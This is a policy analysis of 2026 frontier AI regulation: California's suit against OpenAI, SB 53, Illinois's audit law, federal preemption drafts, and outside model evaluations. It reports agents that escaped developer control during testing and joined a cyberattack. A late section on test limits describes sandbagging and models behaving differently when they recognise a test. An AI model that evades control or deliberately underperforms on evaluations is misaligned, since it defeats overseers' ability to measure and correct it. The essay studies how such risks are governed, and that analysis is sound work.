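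California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27.

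If those figures are right, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents. Some may have been minor, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish every such event. Even so, the gap shows a weakness in the theory behind publication, because outsiders can't compare a company's promises with its conduct if they don't know what it did. The larger number came out only through a state investigation with subpoenas.

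OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet tested either side's account.

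The possible penalties show why the state might prefer the older laws. Xinhua reports that California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law, and there are two named defendants. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But a court might instead count each customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation. With one million customers, the maximum would be $5 billion. California also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide for.

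After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company may have concluded that the law was too weak, or that clearer rules for the whole industry would be better for it than lawsuits. Either way, the request suggests that a major developer had become willing to accept stricter rules than those in the 2025 text.

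### Investigations under consumer law

Other authorities have acted without a frontier AI law. In August 2026, Alabama began investigating whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a letter in which a coalition of states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them safely. SB 53 does not give California the power to order such a halt.

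The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, is also investigating frontier developers. On 2 October 2026, Duball noted reports that the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and others was likely to escalate (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Later that month, CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

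The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. A published framework could help the FTC or California's prosecutors prove deception. But the largest developers had published frameworks before any state required them to, and a false promise in a voluntary document can be deceptive too. The new laws make the most difference when a company would otherwise have published nothing, or withdrawn its framework once the promises became inconvenient.

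### Evidence from pollution planning

Other industries have had management-based rules for long enough that researchers can measure results. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear studied American state laws that required factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws.

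Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to adopt measures that prevented pollution at its source. This is evidence that a planning duty can change what companies do, even when the law lets them choose the measures.

The evidence from factories required to plan cuts in their chemical use supports only a cautious prediction about AI. Many factories may never have looked carefully for such cuts, so a compulsory plan could reveal savings they had missed. The largest AI developers were already planning, so they can expect no such savings. A planning law would probably help most with companies that had no serious framework, but the revenue threshold in the state laws exempts many of them.

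Bennear could also measure the harm in pounds of chemicals released each year. The plants reported those figures themselves, but they all had to report to the same federal inventory. The risk of an AI catastrophe has no such measure, and there are too few frontier developers for a study to compare thousands of regulated companies with thousands of unregulated ones.

Incidents in which a developer loses control of a model might be the nearest substitute. Researchers could use them only if every company applied the same definition and reported to the same body, including for the years before the law took effect. The current numbers are far from that standard. OpenAI, for example, reported 27 incidents in public and more than 80 to investigators.

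## Ways a shared model can exclude or admit other rules

Even if the framework duty barely changes how companies behave, it can still affect which laws come next. It could keep out stricter rules in three ways.

The *legal channel* is a statute that forbids other rules, such as an act of Congress barring states from regulating AI developers. In the *political channel*, legislators treat the existing law as the most that can pass and drop anything stronger before a final vote. The *administrative channel* depends on habit and past investment. Companies and agencies that have organized their staff and procedures around one document have a reason to resist rules that need a different arrangement.

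| Channel | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | A state has the votes for a stricter rule but can't enforce it, and revives it when the ban expires | Stricter rules fail just as often where no ban applies |
| Political | New bills fall back to the existing text, and legislators cite that text as their reason | States start from the existing text, add stricter duties and pass them |
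| Administrative | Duties that reuse the framework pass more easily than duties that need separate machinery | Licences or compute caps pass as easily as audits |

### The executive order and the courts

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and then dropped it, as CSIS recounts. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers, according to Congresswoman Matsui's (2025) letter against a later attempt.

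President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

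The executive order doesn't override any state law. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains that federal law can override state law, but an executive order alone can't. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, before a state law is blocked, the Commerce Department must refer it to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction.

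The order named only one state law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That law dealt with discrimination by AI systems rather than catastrophic risk. xAI sued over it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department then moved to join the case, alleging that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

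No court ruled on Colorado's law. On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement that relies on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC says the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements. This is some evidence that a lawsuit can weaken a state law without a judgment. But Colorado's legislators had already been trying to amend and delay the law, so the lawsuit may only have sped up their efforts.

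As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both could be prime targets. Manatt reports that the task force is considering a free-speech argument against SB 53 as well as Colorado's law, on the theory that a model's outputs are speech and the state may not dictate their content.

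That argument fits SB 53 poorly because the law doesn't regulate what a model outputs. A stronger challenge would be that the state is forcing companies to speak about their own risks. If a court agreed, it might strike down the duty to publish a framework but still allow rules about conduct, such as mandatory testing. A free-speech case could therefore weaken the common model more than its stricter alternatives.

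The Federal Trade Commission raised another theory in July 2026, when it sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that a court finds such a conflict even though Congress never expressly overrode the state law. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. In any case, the theory would be hard to use against SB 53, because Congress hasn't passed a frontier safety law that SB 53 could conflict with.

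On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and preempt state laws on AI development. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress adopts them.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Representative Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Representative Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities had motivated her to join him. The discussion draft they released on 4 June 2026 was a bargain that combined national safety duties with a temporary limit on the states.

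The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) starts from the state template and would require a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework. The developer would also have to hire an outside auditor licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. California and New York set no such standard. However, IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that the draft gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

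The penalties were heavier too. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan gives a maximum of $1 million per day, and federal and state attorneys general could also seek injunctions. A developer that skipped a promised test and took ten days to correct this could owe $10 million, slightly more than the week's delay in the earlier example would cost.

In return, states could not make or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before making the model available, including training it and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. The draft would still allow generally applicable laws, common-law remedies (those developed by courts, such as damages for negligence) and laws about activities at or after deployment.

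On that wording, a state that wanted one of the stricter instruments would face roughly these results:

| State rule | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Yearly audit of how a developer tests models before release | Barred |
| Compulsory outside test before release | Barred |
| Licence to train a model | Barred |
| Licence to release a model | Unclear, because release is deployment but judging whether a model is safe to release is development |
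| Strict liability for harm from a released model | Probably allowed under common law; less certain for a statute aimed only at AI developers |
| Compute cap | Barred |

Even the sponsors' own examples are hard to classify. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists part of California's SB 942 among the laws the draft would preempt. SB 942 requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. A company may build the watermarking into its model before release, but the watermark appears only when someone uses the product, so courts would have had to decide whether the requirement regulates development or use.

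The same document uses a gentler word, "federalize", for what the draft would do to SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft's text makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal duties if they opted in, so California would have kept a role in enforcement but lost much of its power to write the rules.

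Unless Congress renewed them, the preemption and the audit requirement would both end three years after enactment. The states would then recover their powers just as developers stopped needing federal audits. But the administrative channel could remain in place after the ban expired, because companies would have spent up to three years building procedures around the federal framework.

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that a single standard would protect every American and give companies the clarity to invest. The first point is a good one, since most states have no frontier AI law. The second is weaker for now because the three state laws share a template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that they differ mainly in their agencies, audits and whistleblower rules.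 Preemption would remove a few present conflicts, but it would mainly prevent future ones, including those that arise because a state wants more safety.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Suppose federal law requires an outside audit every two years and Illinois requires one every year. If the federal rule is a *floor*, Illinois can keep its yearly audit, and developers in states with no audit law must still get an audit every two years. If the federal rule is a *ceiling*, Illinois can't enforce its stricter requirement, and developers everywhere need only one audit every two years.

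Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. He was right about the states' power over model development. But the draft went further than California's existing law by including audits and a test of whether the framework was adequate. Californians would have gained those protections, though their state could no longer have added to them.

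Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers over how they disclose risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. States could no longer strengthen the common model by adding audits, yet they could apparently still impose licensing, strict liability or compute caps. It is also unclear whether the word "new" would exempt Illinois's audit requirement, which the state had already enacted.

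In November, Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand, which would make the federal rule a floor. A yearly audit is clearly stricter than one every two years, but it is harder to say whether a state that drops audits and tests the models itself is "more protective". Somebody would have to decide, and a developer could sue over the decision.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, in a House with a Democratic majority. So far, no federal statute has excluded any stricter state rule.

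Two states do exclude local rules by law. California's law stops cities and counties from adopting their own frontier AI rules, so San Francisco can't require audits of the developers based there. Illinois also lets only the state regulate frontier AI, while New York's law doesn't address local rules. Few cities could afford to supervise a frontier developer, so excluding local rules probably makes little practical difference.

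### What legislators and companies have done since

New York's retreat in March 2026 is the best evidence for the political channel and for the "lock-in effect" that CSIS tentatively suggested. The best counterevidence comes from Illinois, where legislators started from California's text, added yearly audits, and passed the result within a few months of New York's amendment. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act also combined the template with audits.

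By the summer of 2026, SB 53 was serving more as a starting point for further rules than as a limit on them, at least for audits. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April may also have made legislators willing to go further than they otherwise would have. The shared model may still be making stronger measures politically harder to pass, since no state has enacted a licence requirement or a compute cap.

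The administrative channel has had less time to have visible effects. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws have effectively created a national compliance standard, because frontier developers operate in those states and across the country. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep separate frameworks for compliance, and New York is setting up an office to supervise such frameworks.

If this channel matters, it should affect some alternatives more than others. An auditor needs a written standard to check a company against, and a framework supplies one. A licensing agency has to judge the developer or the model, and a compute cap needs reliable measurements of training runs, so neither depends much on the framework. Audits have spread first, but they are also less intrusive than a licence or a cap and would probably have spread first anyway. A better test would be whether companies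 oppose a new rule because it's strict or because it requires a different kind of paperwork.

### Routes to stricter rules

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act can permanently prevent stricter state rules. A legislature can amend or repeal laws passed by an earlier one, and California has no power over New York's laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's accounts of the state laws describe limits on local rules but none on later state legislation.

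*Rulemaking* is the fastest route, and so far New York has the most freedom to use it. Its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act "as needed", without new legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. The department could, for example, require each framework to name its tests and give a number for every threshold, but it probably could not set a limit on acceptable risk.

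*Scheduled reviews* are slower. California's yearly review of definitions could lead the legislature to cover models below 10^26 operations, but it doesn't extend to new duties such as audits. New York's supervisory office can use its yearly reports to recommend changes to any part of the Act.

The same text would be much harder to change as federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct SB 53 if it becomes outdated, whereas updating a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the change. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which developers are covered and what their frameworks must contain. The June draft partly met this aim by authorising the Secretary of Commerce to set minimum quality standards and update key definitions.

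Illinois also prevents developers from using a weaker federal standard to avoid its audits. All three states let a developer follow a designated federal standard in place of certain state requirements if the two are substantially equivalent, but in Illinois the federal standard must require third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. Congress could still override the whole Illinois law.

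### Whether disclosure leads to stricter rules

Supporters of disclosure laws often present them as a first step toward stricter rules. They argue that regulators can't write a sensible limit on biological risk until they know what companies test for and where they set their thresholds. Published frameworks supply that information, and regulators can then make the best practices compulsory. Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that this could achieve a lot, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have far outscored the median company.

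CSIS similarly argues that states are test beds whose experience should inform federal law. The June draft, for example, took its provision for licensed auditors from laws that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted. Representative Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the bill "only the first step" in a statement published by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

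The counterargument is that a first step can reduce the pressure to take a second. A legislator who has voted for an AI safety law can tell voters that the problem is being handled, and a company can answer its critics by pointing to its compliance. The published information may also be of little use, because a regulator can learn almost nothing about which safeguards work from a framework that promises "appropriate safeguards".

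In 2026, Illinois and the sponsors in Congress went further than SB 53, which had already passed, and this counts against the strongest version of this reply. But these events support the stepping-stone argument less than they seem to. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act already included audits, so the idea didn't depend on SB 53's disclosures. Trahan was responding to Mythos, whose abilities Anthropic might well have announced without any legal duty. California says it learned of most of OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents through an investigation rather than from public disclosures.

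The stepping-stone argument needs an example of legislators adding a requirement because of something in a published framework or transparency report. California's first recommendations, due on 1 January 2027, could lead to one if they use the published reports to show that the law doesn't cover some dangerous models.

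## Compliance audits and mandated evaluations

Audits have spread further than any other addition to the duty to publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois made them compulsory in July 2026, and six large companies have since voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors. These auditors check whether a developer kept its commitments. Testing whether its model is dangerous is a separate task, so a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

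### Passing the audit and failing the test

In its framework, the hypothetical developer promises that its staff will run its 100 biology tasks before each release, and that it will add safeguards if the model completes more than 20. The staff give the model each task once. It refuses many of them and completes 15, so the chief executive approves a release with no extra safeguards.

Some months later, an auditor reads the test logs, finds the score of 15 and sees the chief executive's signature. The company did everything it promised, so the auditor reports full compliance.

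An outside evaluator then tests the same model, using a version the company has trained not to refuse. She connects it to the web and allows ten attempts at each task. This time it completes 45. An attacker who found a way around the refusals could get much the same help, so the model is dangerous by the company's threshold. The auditor made no mistake, because the framework didn't specify how hard the staff had to try.

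A developer that forgets to test a harmless model fails the audit, even though an evaluator would find nothing wrong with the model. An evaluator who sees only the model also won't learn whether the developer secures its weights properly or who approved the release, but an auditor can check both.

Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois law, made the same point when the governor signed it. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes him as saying that a company could promise four steps, take all four and have an evaluator confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He called the law a huge step forward and wanted the next step to be outside judgments on whether models are ready for release.

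### What SB 315 requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's requirement to write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten matters, and adds a yearly audit.

Summaries of the law disagree about when it starts. Dougherty gives 1 January 2028 for the whole law, whereas Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, correctly describe a start in 2027 with some duties delayed. The statute sets these dates:

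| Duty | Starts |
|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of its costs | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish transparency reports, report critical incidents, make no false statements, protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect |
| Write, publish and follow a framework | 1 January 2028 |
| Hire an auditor every year | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer, if later |

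Illinois's delay to the framework duty makes little practical difference, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework. But the clause that lets Illinois fine a developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" has no delayed start, so the Attorney General could try to fine a company in 2027 for breaking the framework it wrote for California. The company would reply that its duty to comply doesn't begin in Illinois until 2028, which seems the better reading.

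The developer chooses the auditor, and the state doesn't license or approve auditors. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists.

*Independence.* Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must also disclose any conflicts of interest among the staff who worked on the audit. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could audit a developer while also selling it consulting services. The Act also doesn't prevent a developer from replacing an auditor who wrote an unwelcome report.

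The auditor assesses compliance with the section of the Act that contains the framework duty. The auditor has to check whether the framework covers the ten matters, whether the company followed it, whether the transparency reports are complete, and whether public statements about compliance were misleading. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit covers them only where the framework itself deals with them.

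The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material departures and recommend improvements. Skipping a biology test would presumably be a material departure, but finishing a yearly review a week late might not be. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The lead auditor signs it.

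Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. The Attorney General, the only official who can sue a developer for breaking its framework, may therefore start with no more information than the public has. The Attorney General could seek the full text in an investigation. The legislature seems to have expected the state to obtain it sometimes, because the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests.

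A developer that doesn't have the audit done, or doesn't follow its framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

An audit makes it much more likely that someone will discover a broken promise, but it doesn't raise the fine. Holding back a model for a week cost the $50 billion developer in the earlier example about $9.6 million. Even if an auditor were certain to find a skipped test, the maximum first fine would cover only about a tenth of that:

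$1 million ÷ $9.6 million ≈ 10%

The figure is about 31% for a repeat violation. The audit would have to influence such a company mainly through embarrassment, pressure from customers and investors, and the risk that prosecutors use a signed report in a larger case under consumer law.

### The vote in Illinois

The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Dougherty reports that all five opponents were Republicans.

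OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill requiring AI safety audits. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit clause in committee. Google, Meta and xAI didn't immediately respond to NBC News's request for comment, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*.

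California and New York had both dropped audits from their bills after industry opposition, so the support of two leading developers may have been decisive in Illinois. OpenAI seems to have expected to face state laws anyway and wanted them to match. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told senators in April that federal action would be best but that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel".

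Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*, reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information. A developer such as Anthropic knows more than most legislators about what an auditor would need to see, but it also has an interest in limiting what auditors see. The available accounts don't show which changes Anthropic asked for.

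### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

The EU Code nearly reverses the Illinois arrangement. Under Measure 1.3, signatories assess for themselves whether they followed their frameworks, but Appendix 3.5 requires them to have independent outsiders test their models, in addition to their own tests.

The duty applies separately to each systemic risk, so a company can't meet it for cyberattacks by using an expert in biological weapons. Evaluators must know the subject, have experience of testing models, keep the work secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The company must give them adequate access, information, time and computing power.

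Under the Code, evaluators should, where appropriate, be able to use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and examine its written reasoning or internal calculations. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission, which makes it harder to train a later model on the answers. Under these rules, the evaluator in the opening example would have had a good chance of discovering that the model could complete 45 tasks, three times as many as the company's staff had found.

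A company can avoid outside evaluation in two situations, one of which is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an accepted reference model. The reference can be a model that was already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025, if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The company could therefore release a new model without outside testing even if no outsider tested the reference model.

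In the other situation, the company looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose a model completes 13 biology tasks and the company normally adds a safety margin of five. The adjusted result of 18 is below the threshold of 20 for stronger safeguards. Without an outside evaluator, the company might decide to use a margin of eight, which would raise the result to 21 and require those safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how much larger the margin should be, so another company could leave it almost unchanged.

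Samwald and colleagues leave the search for evaluators to the company, which gives it some control over the outcome. The company could demand security arrangements that only a few large organisations can afford and then report that no evaluator qualified. The AI Office could challenge this only if it has staff who know which evaluators were available.

The European think tank interface recommended a slightly stricter rule, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only after a failed four-week search. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators. An official list would make it harder for a company to claim that nobody was qualified. Appendix 3.5 doesn't create such a list, although small and medium-sized signatories can ask the AI Office for help.

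### Independent verification in Virginia and Connecticut

Virginia and Connecticut have taken up another approach, in which the government approves private "independent verification organisations" to check AI products against safety goals rather than against the developer's own framework.

A Virginia bill, as introduced, would have let organisations apply for a state licence as verifiers, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) instead ordered the commission to report on the scheme's feasibility by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist and, if it favoured the scheme, whether a state agency could license the verifiers.

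Connecticut went further and authorised a pilot. According to Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five organisations, which develop technical criteria for meeting the state's goals. AI companies volunteer their products for verification. Companies whose products pass get a seal of approval and "evidentiary support", meaning they could use the verification to help defend themselves if someone sues them. Researchers at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

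The pilot first passed in SB 5, which the governor signed (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). The legislature then passed HB 5222, with a replacement clause that the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) called "substantially similar".

Because the scheme is voluntary, the companies with the riskiest products can stay out. Those that join may also choose whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy, since up to five would be competing for their business. The state could counter this by withdrawing approval from lax verifiers, but it would need a way to identify them. The pilot may be most useful as an experiment. If verifiers can agree on useful criteria for ordinary AI products, it would be harder to argue that nobody knows how to write such criteria.

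### Federal testing and the White House Accord

The federal government tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give its AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testing is still voluntary, so a company can legally withhold a model.

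President Trump issued an executive order in June 2026 that also dealt with testing. But an executive order can't force private companies to hand over their models unless a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power.

A Senate bill would have given reviewers access to models 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it. A comparison with the EU Code suggests that 45 days was realistic. The Code's example of a suitable minimum is 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. Reviewers who took that long would leave the company 17 days to study the results and strengthen its safeguards.

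How much such a rule would cost depends on when the 45 days begin. If reviewers worked alongside the company's own testers, it might cost almost nothing. If they had to wait for a finished model, the $50 billion developer would lose about $62 million, using the earlier figure for a week's delay:

$9.6 million × 45 ÷ 7 ≈ $62 million

Reviewing a model before it is finished is cheaper, but the company might train it further after the reviewers approve it. Users would then get a different version from the one they reviewed.

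On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".

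If the companies keep to this schedule, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But they will choose those auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. A company that misses the deadline faces no fine under the Accord, but it might face a consumer protection case if it falsely told the public that it had complied.

The Accord weakens one argument against compulsory audits, that audits are impossible. Google and Meta had not publicly backed the Illinois bill, yet both have now agreed to hire auditors, so they will find it harder to make that argument in other states. They can still object to the details or to making audits compulsory.

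### Too few auditors and no agreed standards

TechNet complained in Illinois that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The other trade groups similarly argued that no certified auditors or established methods existed.

The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told Schweikert that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the audits. A critic of the bill interviewed by Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, named the same two groups. Specialists know how to test a model but may never have audited a company's internal controls, and accountants have the opposite problem, so they will probably have to work together.

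The NYU Stern Center adds that the audits don't start until 2028, and that the law will create demand for people who can do them. That is plausible, because few firms would train auditors before anyone had to hire them. There are also few clients. Epoch AI's list from May 2026 had only three models above 10^26 operations, so the country may need only a handful of audit teams.

The lack of standards is a more serious problem, though it affects audits less than evaluations. An auditor can check that a company ran a promised test without having a theory of AI safety. The NYU Stern Center calls the Illinois audit "relatively modest" because the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

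That modesty has a drawback, as the centre also recognises. It quotes a typical promise, "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor can't meaningfully check because a company keeps it whether or not it seeks outside advice. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is nearly as hard to check. The auditor would either have to decide what is appropriate, which is the subjective judgment that TechNet fears, or accept the company's view.

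California's short-lived audit clause of July 2025 would also have required auditors to check whether the safety framework was clear. Illinois's law has no such requirement and could encourage vagueness, because auditors can more easily find violations of precise promises. Developers have until 2028 to remove such promises from their frameworks, and Zhu's study found that most changes to existing commitments have weakened them.

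Illinois could reduce the problem without a new law. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. The guidance could ask auditors to list every promise that was too vague to check. A company might then have to publish a report showing that half of its framework could not be checked, which would be embarrassing even if the company had broken no rule.

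### Auditors who depend on their clients

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can reward a lenient one with more work. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope that the developer will hire it again next year.

The small number of frontier developers makes it easy to find enough auditors, but it also makes those auditors easier to pressure. A firm that audits two frontier developers would lose half of its audit business by offending one of them, whereas a large accounting firm could lose the same client with little effect on its revenue. The specialist firms, which understand models best, are therefore likely to be the most financially dependent on their clients.

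Supporters can reply that auditors also have reputations to protect, because the lead auditor signs a public report that a later scandal could show to be wrong. This incentive is strongest when the truth is likely to come out, for instance through a whistleblower or an investigation, and weaker when a dangerous model happens never to cause a disaster.

A better remedy would be for the state to assign the auditors. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. Developers would still bear the cost, but they couldn't choose a friendlier auditor. The state would need enough expertise to choose well, which is also a problem for the European AI Office.

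### What a test can prove

A deeper objection to evaluations is that no test can establish that a model is safe. Testers may not find the best way to draw out an ability, and models can behave differently when they recognise a test. The Code calls for signatories to guard against "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs below its ability, but this is still difficult.

Even a perfectly honest test proves less than it seems to. Suppose evaluators try 300 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time. If each attempt actually had a 1% chance of success, they would still see 300 failures in a row about one time in twenty:

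0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The testers therefore can't confidently rule out a success rate of 1%. At that rate, a million attempts by real users would succeed about 10,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the testers are as skilled and inventive as the attackers, which they may not be.

The objection is correct, but it only shows that a good result doesn't prove a model is safe. Testing is still useful because a bad result is much more informative. If an evaluator gets a model to complete 45 tasks, nobody can reasonably claim that it can do only 15. Developers also rely on such tests when deciding whether to release a model, so if the tests are too weak to use in a law, they are also too weak to use in a developer's own safety framework.

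A compulsory test could still create false confidence. A company could advertise that its model had "passed", and officials might become less vigilant. The Connecticut pilot is particularly exposed to this risk because it offers a seal of approval and help in court. Reports that describe what evaluators tried, how long they had and what access they lacked would mislead people less than a pass mark would.

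### Extending the duty or replacing it

The Illinois audit extends the duty to publish and follow a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law as using the same "core regulatory template" as California and New York, with an audit added. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader move from transparency to verification. Both descriptions are fair, because an outside auditor now checks the company's claims but the company still writes the standard. Without the company's framework, the auditor would have little to check.

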